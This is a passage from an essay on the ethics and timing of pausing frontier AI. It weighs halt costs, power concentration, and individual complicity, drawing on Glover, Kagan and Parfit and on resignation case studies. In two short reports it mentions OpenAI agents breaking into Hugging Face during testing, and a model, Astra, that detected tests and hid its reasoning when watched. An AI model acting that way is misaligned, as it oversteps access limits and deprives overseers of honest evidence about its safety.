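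Neither death rate is quite right for people alive today, because a young person's risk of dying starts low and rises with age. The last row is for someone who cares mainly about the survival of civilisation, including future generations. Carlsmith thinks ignoring future people would be a glaring moral omission, and he expects a wise and well-coordinated world would delay superintelligence by at least a few years, perhaps quite a bit longer.

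The result also depends on how fast safety improves. If the risk fell by only a hundredth of its value each year, someone who used the 0.75 percent death rate should launch at once. Carlsmith therefore criticises campaigners who would continue a halt even if the remaining risk were 1 percent or less. If civilisation faces a 0.1 percent chance of some other catastrophe each year, removing a 1 percent risk from AI can justify a delay of at most about ten years.

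In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that, all things considered, he wouldn't endorse counting only the interests of existing people, but he thought it worth working out what that view implies. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom's figures imply that people who are old, poor or sick have more to gain from a fast launch, but they may not want to take the risk.

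Supporters of a halt also point out that it would delay only the benefits that existing models can't provide. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) argues that today's models could still transform science, medicine and the economy. Carlsmith adds that if these models reduced disease or the risk of a pandemic, waiting would become less dangerous and a longer delay more attractive. Bostrom doubts that AI short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then take time to reach patients worldwide. AI could also make waiting more dangerous, for example by helping someone create a biological weapon.

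### Money and power

A halt would immediately cost investors in AI a lot of money, and Scher and colleagues accept that the halt they propose would hurt industry and financial markets. If a halt worked, its main benefit would be that a disaster didn't happen, which voters might not notice. AI companies would still earn money from their existing models and could spend some of it on lobbying for a restart. This is a reason to doubt AI Impacts' suggestion that an industry loses influence once it is banned from developing a product.

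*The Closing Window* warns that the losses could be much larger if states had to switch off chips that inspectors couldn't reliably monitor. People would then lose the use of existing models, and being able to keep using them is the strongest reply to the complaint that a halt delays AI's benefits.

Carlsmith worries most that an international halt would concentrate power. Even a body that only forbids large training runs needs the power to stop people. If it also decides which projects are safe enough to proceed, it can choose who builds the most powerful technology in the world, and it may choose its own members to build it. In the draft agreement, an Executive Council that begins with only the United States and China would govern the whole system. Holliday told Nautilus that under the hardwired pause, factories could make chips that run only approved models. That would help keep dangerous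 models out of use, but a government could also refuse to approve a model for criticising it.

Spreading these decisions among more countries would make them harder to abuse, but it would also slow the response when someone found a way around the rules, which is why Scher and colleagues prefer a small council.

A halt may also help authoritarian states. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed halt would give up America's technological lead, and Carlsmith warns against ceding ground unwisely. If China secretly continued while the United States stopped, it could gain the lead in the technology most likely to decide a future conflict. The temptation to cheat would grow as methods improved, because a secret project would need fewer chips. Carlsmith also fears a backlash if governments introduced a halt so badly that it imposed burdens without making anyone safer. People might then reject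 a better plan when they needed one.

Which of these dangers apply depends on the kind of halt. A national law that made American companies wait a few months would create little new power abroad, but it would use up some of the country's lead. A global halt would protect the lead from rivals who obeyed it, but it would require a powerful international body. Carlsmith supports preparing to restrain AI and thinks even a short delay could help a lot. He also accepts that the side effects of a particular halt could make it worse than no halt, even if the risk from AI was still large.

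### Using the time and deciding when to stop waiting

A halt is more useful if researchers can study AI safety while it lasts. Carlsmith considers this research the main purpose of a halt, and wants it done on actual AI systems, with help from AI the researchers have good reason to trust. People who think this work is too dangerous, or unlikely to succeed with present methods, might use the time differently. Bostrom reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an indefinite global ban, suggest genetically engineering exceptionally intelligent people to manage the eventual transition. That would take decades, so their plan requires a much longer halt than Carlsmith's.

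In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop a system capable of AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely. He expects safety research to be most productive during that pause, when developers have the system and can test it.

A late pause would let researchers study the finished system, but it has serious disadvantages. The developer would have to resist pressure to release an extremely valuable product, rivals might be close behind, and thieves might steal the system. It could also be dangerous during testing, as OpenAI's agents were when they broke into Hugging Face. Bostrom himself warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

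Governments would also have to decide what would end a pause. They could set a date, such as ten years from the start. Companies could plan for a fixed date, but it might arrive before AI was safe. Governments could instead wait until scientists agreed that it was safe to proceed. Scher and colleagues cite a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Researchers disagree so much about the risk that consensus could take decades, and a few determined sceptics might prevent it altogether.

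Carlsmith prefers to set safety standards for each new level of capability, so developers could proceed one step at a time and might have to stop again. He would let officials adjust the standards if unapproved projects were catching up, since a cautious developer can't reduce the danger much by waiting while a reckless one overtakes it. This is more flexible than a fixed date, but it gives officials more power and companies more to lobby about.

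Any standard based on safety needs tests that people can trust. In one of Bostrom's models, developers launch early if a system keeps passing its tests and wait longer if it keeps failing. These tests identify very dangerous systems better than they distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. Real tests may be even less reliable. 80,000 Hours reports that Astra detected about half the time that researchers were testing it, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers said they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it.

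A company that pauses alone needs a condition for resuming training. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends pauses in which a company moves its staff to safety work and products, and resumes training if its rivals don't follow. This limits the company's losses. But Irving also warns that the evidence of how rivals are responding would be ambiguous, and that companies seldom act on such evidence. For example, if a competitor announced its own pause six weeks later, the company would have to decide whether the competitor had really stopped and whether it would have done so anyway.

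The length of a pause would depend heavily on what happened if governments couldn't agree whether to extend it. If it expired unless every party voted to renew it, one government could end it even after a large overhang had built up. If it continued until every party voted to lift it, one government could prolong it for decades, perhaps because it had fallen behind and wanted to hold back its rivals.

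## What is one person responsible for if others would carry on anyway?

Hardly anyone who works on frontier AI will ever vote on whether to extend a pause. A researcher who thinks the work is too dangerous can resign, but her company will fill the job and its rivals will keep training models, so she might conclude that she may as well stay.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this reasoning in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he doesn't. Glover points out that almost anyone could use this excuse, even hired killers and torturers, because someone else is always willing to do their work. We wouldn't accept it from them, but it is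 hard to say what is wrong with it, especially for people who judge acts by their consequences.

The scientist's argument has five steps:

1. If I refuse to do this work, someone else will do it.
2. The results will then be just as bad as if I had done it.
3. So my refusal would make no difference.
4. An act is wrong only if it makes the results worse.
5. So it isn't wrong for me to do the work.

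Steps 1 and 2 are factual claims that may be true of one job and false of another. Step 4 is a moral claim, and many philosophers reject it because they think it can be wrong to take part in something harmful even if doing so doesn't affect the outcome. A separate question is what each person owes to an effort that can succeed only if many people join.

Even if the argument that others would carry on anyway is right, it gives no reason to take a job at an AI company. Someone who says it makes no difference whether she works there can't also say she works there to make AI safer.

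### What a resignation removes

Suppose a researcher's replacement would be 95 percent as productive. If she left, the project would lose only 5 percent of her contribution. If she was one of 2,000 people on a two-year project, and everyone contributed equally, the project would finish about 26 minutes later.

This leaves out the time it takes to hire someone. If her job stays empty for three months, the company loses about 29 percent of her first year's work instead of 5 percent. If her replacement comes from a rival AI company, that company also has a vacancy to fill, and the total loss depends on who fills the last job in the chain.

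Her next job may matter more than her old one. She might move to a competitor and speed up its work, or she might study AI safety or advise a legislature. Glover makes a similar point about the weapons scientist. If he turned the job down, he could look for more useful research, which the other applicants probably wouldn't have done.

The 95 percent also measures only productivity. A replacement who writes code almost as fast may be far less willing to report a failed safety test, which would give a careful researcher a reason to stay. But if she is unusually good at making models more capable, her carefulness may not make up for how much she speeds up development.

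We also can't work out what a group could do by adding up what each member could do alone. If 200 researchers resigned one at a time over many years, and each replacement was 95 percent as productive, the company would lose the equivalent of 10 researchers. If all 200 left in the same month, their replacements might be only 60 percent as productive, and the company would lose the equivalent of 80.

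### Small contributions and small chances

Some people accept that they make a difference but consider it too small to matter. Glover answers with a story in which a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch. A week later they feel guilty about harming people, so each takes a single bean from every plate instead. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so every bandit goes home thinking he has hurt nobody. But the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before. Glover concludes that when a hundred such acts add up to a noticeable harm, each person has done a hundredth of it.

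This works for harms that build up gradually, but an AI catastrophe either happens or doesn't. Glover compares such outcomes to an election, in which a candidate who wins by one vote still wins outright. A voter who somehow knew how everyone else would vote could change the result only if it was that close.

People usually don't know how close they are to a threshold. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) imagines a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases have no effect on his orders, but every twenty-fifth one leads him to order another crate. A customer who doesn't know where she is in the sequence has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer. Her expected effect is one more chicken suffering, the same as if the butcher ordered one chicken per customer.

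The same method applies to someone who speaks out about AI. Suppose she has a 1 in 10,000 chance of tipping a decision that would delay a risk by a year. The expected delay is about 53 minutes for everyone. If the risk is a catastrophe that would otherwise certainly kill eight billion people, 53 minutes each comes to about 800,000 years of life. If the catastrophe has only a 10 percent chance of happening, the expected gain is about 80,000 years.

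The calculation depends on the 1 in 10,000 figure, which nobody knows how to measure. Kagan's customer has a 1 in 25 chance only if she has no special information. An employee often has some. She may know, for example, that the board is evenly split or that the chief executive has already made up his mind. An organisation may also have so much slack that it doesn't respond to small changes, like a shop that always orders too much and throws the rest away. And a badly judged warning could make people less willing to listen to the next one.

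Delaying AI by a year also just postpones the risk unless people use the year to make AI safer. And if a safe superintelligence would have prevented all of the world's 170,000 deaths a day, a 1 in 10,000 chance of delaying it by a year would lead to an expected 6,200 additional deaths. Someone who thinks the danger from AI is slight should therefore be reluctant to speak in favour of delay, however small her influence.

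In some cases, there may be no threshold. Kagan discusses a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which raises the current too little for the victim to feel. He argues that such cases do contain triggers, since at some point one more switch must change what the victim would say about the pain. In a 2011 reply, the philosopher Julia Nefsky objected that "in more pain" may be a vague term with no exact boundary, so a thousand switches could together cause agony even if no single one changes how the victim feels.

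A profession's reputation may work similarly. If hundreds of researchers refused to work on frontier AI, the work might become disreputable, but perhaps no single refusal would have made it so. If Nefsky is right, we can't always explain why somebody should refuse by pointing to a small chance that her refusal will be decisive.

### Taking part in something harmful

Suppose two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither gunman made a difference to whether he died, so step 4 would excuse them both. Derek Parfit, whose book *Reasons and Persons* (1984) prompted Kagan's paper, thought that excusing them on these grounds was a mistake in moral arithmetic. He argued that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

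Parfit also rejected the idea that each member of a group is responsible for an equal share of what the group does. In Kagan's example, five people save 25 lives, although four would have been enough. If each of the five gets credit for five lives, the fifth person did better by helping them than she would have by saving one other person on her own. That can't be right, since the 25 would have lived without her.

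Parfit's view is harder to apply to an AI researcher. The group that could jointly prevent a dangerous project includes the people working on it now and everyone who would take their jobs, most of whom have never met. Kagan also points out that even if a group ought to act differently, we still need to explain what one member should do when the others won't.

Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law, avoids this problem in *Complicity* (2000). One of his main examples is the 1945 bombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that each crew added very little to the destruction. Kutz holds each airman accountable for the whole bombing because he intentionally took part in it, regardless of how much difference he made. By the same reasoning, someone who helps to train a dangerous model can't escape responsibility by showing that a colleague would have done the same work.

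However, complicity requires the joint project to be wrong or harmful, and people who work at AI companies disagree about whether theirs is. A researcher who expects AI to cure diseases safely isn't in the position of an airman bombing a city. But a researcher who believes her company is exposing everyone to a serious risk of extinction without their consent can't reject Kutz's conclusion just because someone else would take her job.

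The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a case in which, if a chemist named George refuses a job, it will go to someone likely to do more harm. George has young children and badly needs work, but he strongly opposes biological and chemical weapons. An older colleague can get him a job developing them, and tells him that the other candidate would do the research with much more enthusiasm. If consequences are all that matter, George should take the job and work slowly.

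Williams thought George would be right to refuse. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) summarises two of his reasons. Someone who considers only consequences holds George responsible for too much, including what the other candidate does. George would also lose his integrity if he had to drop his deepest commitments whenever someone else's plans made that useful.

George is easy to sympathise with, but Williams doesn't specify how much harm the other candidate would do. If that candidate would slightly improve a weapon that nobody ever uses, George can reasonably put his own commitments first. But if the candidate's work would kill thousands of people and George could prevent that by taking the job, refusing it begins to look self-indulgent. Williams gives people a reason not to treat themselves as interchangeable tools, but he doesn't show that everyone who takes such a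 job is acting wrongly.

Another common reply to "someone else will" is to ask what would happen if everyone reasoned like that. Glover reports the philosopher David Lyons's objection that, to be fair to the scientist, this question must describe his situation fully. We should ask what would happen if every qualified scientist took such a job *when an equally good replacement would take it otherwise*. Nothing would change, which is what the scientist argued in the first place. If we leave out what others will do, we may get terrible advice. For example, a state that imagined everyone disarming might disarm alone and be destroyed.

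### What one owes to a joint effort

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young distinguished being to blame for an injustice from being responsible for helping to end it. For example, a shopper who buys a cheap shirt made in a sweatshop hasn't wronged the workers in the way a brutal factory owner has. But because the shopper takes part in the system, in Young's view she shares a responsibility to work with others to change it. How much she should do depends on her power, how much she benefits from the system, her interest in changing it, and whether she belongs to a group that can act together.

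Someone who uses a chatbot at work is like the shopper. If she cancelled her subscription, no company would notice, and her employer may not give her a choice. An engineer at a frontier company has more responsibility by nearly every measure. She is well paid, has skills the company needs, and has thousands of colleagues who could organise, as those who signed the July letter did. Unlike George, she can usually afford to lose her job.

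Voting is the easiest contribution most people can make. If a voter has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the winner would delay a risk by a year, her vote delays the risk by an expected three seconds or so. Glover thinks the better reason to vote is often its effect on other people. A party that does badly looks hopeless, so it loses more votes next time, while a small party that does unexpectedly well can attract people who had dismissed it. A campaign for a pause could gain or lose supporters in the same way.

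Some people think that fairness requires us to contribute even when we have no effect. Glover says that someone who stops helping to push a car makes the others work harder, while someone who doesn't vote creates no extra work for anyone. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) replies that a person can be unfair by leaving a task to others even if she doesn't add to their burden. This is convincing when the person benefits from a joint effort, but less so when nobody else is doing anything, because then she isn't taking advantage of anyone.

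In later work, Nefsky proposes that an act can help bring something about without being decisive, as long as the effort might still fail because too few people do their part. On this view, signing a petition has a point while the outcome is open, but not after the government has agreed to its demands. An engineer who would resign only if 200 colleagues joined her can also say so in advance. This is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning alone, and it lets her colleagues know that they wouldn't be alone either.

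### Joining a company that one thinks is dangerous

In November 2025, Joe Carlsmith left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he put the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's entire future at 10 percent or more, and said no one, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He thought the medical and economic benefits didn't justify the risk, and that the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence was that someone else might build it anyway.

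He nevertheless expects Anthropic to do more good than harm. Frontier companies can study the most capable models, share evidence of danger and support regulation with unusual credibility, and he thinks Anthropic is more likely than others to do these things. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he warns that a fair comparison has to include what all its staff would be doing instead.

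Carlsmith doesn't think his decision depends on Anthropic being good for the world. Someone who joins a harmful organisation will normally strengthen whatever it does, but their own work may do enough good to outweigh that. He recognises that taking part might still be wrong, and relies on his strong sense that some people he knows are right to work on safety at AI companies. This is a rather weak answer to Kutz, because people tend to judge their friends generously. He gives a fuller answer to people who think that anyone who wants AI restrained should work for that from outside the companies. He argues that a company can promote restraint too, for example by setting a good standard for evaluating danger, and that somebody has to use the extra time restraint would provide to learn how to make AI safe.

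He also considers whether Anthropic should stop, since that is the policy it wants every developer to follow. He rejects this because some developers say they would continue whatever anyone else did. If so, Anthropic's restraint wouldn't be part of a common policy. Glover raises much the same problem about a state that disarms alone. The argument applies only as long as those developers mean what they say.

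Working inside a company can also change a person's judgement. Carlsmith arranged to write freely about AI if he made clear that he was speaking for himself, but Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there. A commenter asked why he was comfortable taking shares in the company when he might have to advise it to do something that would lower their value. He replied that the conflict of interest was real, but he would accept the shares for now, partly because he could give much of the money away and partly for his own security and freedom. He would leave if he decided that working there was a mistake, but he thought he was more likely to leave because he could do better work elsewhere.

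### Founding a safer rival

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a competitor, so they plainly thought it mattered who built advanced AI. Amodei writes that he was haunted early on by the question of whether to work in the field at all. He came to believe that a careful company could make the whole industry less risky than it would be without that company. His mechanism is a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice that attracts researchers, and other companies copy it so they can keep recruiting. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people.

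Amodei admits that the strategy works best for a company that is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the field. The blogger thezvi replies that Anthropic therefore leads its competitors in two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He doesn't think this is a good trade, because he finds even the best current safety practices woefully inadequate. He also suspects that some applicants mention a safety practice because they think it will help them get hired.

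A made-up example shows what they disagree about. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent if an existing company builds advanced AI first, and 20 percent if a careful newcomer does. If the newcomer has an even chance of being first, its arrival lowers the overall risk to 25 percent. But if the extra competition makes everyone rush and adds 6 points to both figures, the overall risk becomes 31 percent, slightly higher than without the newcomer. If rivals then copied the newcomer's practices, cutting every company's risk by 3 points, the overall risk would fall to 28 percent. Amodei has good evidence that rivals copy some practices, such as the promise to admit embedded evaluators. But nobody has measured how much Anthropic has sped up the race, so his claim that it has reduced the overall risk remains unproven.

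### Leaving

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, worked on the atomic bomb because he feared Germany would build one first. He had doubts from the start about being at Los Alamos, but according to the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he kept working because the Germans might still find a shortcut. In March 1944 he was shocked to hear General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late that year he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear the Germans would fail.

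In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat lists the reasons his colleagues gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed most of the scientists had no moral scruples about their work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

His departure didn't stop the project, which tested a bomb less than seven months later. It couldn't influence his colleagues much either, because the head of intelligence at Los Alamos forbade him to discuss his reasons. Officially, he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland. His influence came afterwards, when he moved into medical physics and helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from rival countries discussed how to reduce the nuclear danger. He and Pugwash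 shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Counting only the work Los Alamos lost would leave out nearly all of what he achieved by leaving.

Rotblat worked on the bomb for a reason that could stop applying, and he left when it did. Someone who works on frontier AI only because a more dangerous rival might otherwise win should be able to say what evidence about the rival would change her mind. The behaviour of Rotblat's colleagues suggests that people easily find new reasons to carry on when the original one no longer applies.

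Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic much more publicly on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic (PBS, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He accused the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026). He also urged other employees to rethink their work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026).

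Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares. He still owned shares in OpenAI, whose value his warning could also have hurt. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he expected a company under pressure to race to cut corners eventually. He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. His resignation is therefore better evidence of what some insiders fear than of misconduct at Anthropic.

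The company could presumably replace a researcher who had been there four months easily, but his announcement had over 115 million views within about a day. Lichtenberg (2026) observes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that similar earlier warnings had attracted less attention. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards team, had resigned in February with a letter warning that the world was in peril (NE Herald, *‘World in peril’*, 2026). Nobody could have predicted from these cases which resignation would reach the public.

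Amodei called for a slowdown four days after Coxon's announcement, but he gave other reasons, and we don't know whether the resignation influenced him. Attention to a resignation may also fade before anyone acts. Still, people who leave publicly can affect those who stay. Glover wrote that "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less". He also thought a scientist who took the weapons job and then campaigned against such research would look like a hypocrite. Carlsmith and Amodei face that suspicion whenever they call for restraint, though their positions give them access and technical credibility that most outside campaigners lack.

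### Why power matters

An outcome that is practically inevitable for an engineer may be easy for a government to prevent. The table uses invented chances and the same imaginary decision as before, which would delay a risk by a year.

| Person | Chance of tipping the decision | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|
| Voter | 1 in 10 million | 3 seconds |
| Employee who speaks out | 1 in 10,000 | 53 minutes |
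| Legislator in a divided chamber | 1 in 100 | 3.7 days |
| Head of government | 1 in 2 | 6 months |

If the delay would be good, the head of government has about 5,000 times as much reason to act as the employee. Personal sacrifice is also a weaker excuse for the head of government, who might lose some popularity for an expected six months of delay, while the employee might lose her career for an expected 53 minutes.

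Powerful people can also change what others do. An engineer who says that others would carry on can hardly influence whether they do. But when a chief executive says the same about his rivals, those rivals watch what he does and sometimes copy it. A legislator who says that companies will race whatever happens could help to pass a law to stop them, and they race partly because no such law exists.

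One company can't stop the whole field, but it may still make a difference. In Gan's model of three racing companies, the chance of catastrophe fell from 75 to 57 percent when one company slowed down alone. The figures are illustrative, but an executive who believed anything like them couldn't call slowing down pointless. Carlsmith adds that a company might drop out of the race because it refuses to be the one that destroys humanity, even if another company may do so. It could then use its staff and money for safety research that it shares with everyone.

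Executives can also argue that if they slowed down too much, investors might replace them with someone more reckless. Similarly, a legislator who voted for an unpopular law might lose her seat to someone who would repeal it. This risk can be a good reason to choose when to take a stand, but it is a poor reason never to take one, because there is no advantage in keeping a leader who always does what his replacement would do. Leaders of AI companies also tend to own the most shares, as Carlsmith notes, so they should be especially suspicious of arguments for continuing.

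People with little power still have duties that don't depend on changing the outcome. An engineer whose manager asks her to hide a failed safety test from a regulator shouldn't do it, even if a colleague would. Glover's scientist may have a large family and no other job offers, and Glover accepts that the side effects may then not count against taking the work. But being poor doesn't entitle the scientist to lie about what the weapons do. An AI researcher who needs her salary can still answer a legislator's questions honestly or vote for candidates who would regulate her employer.
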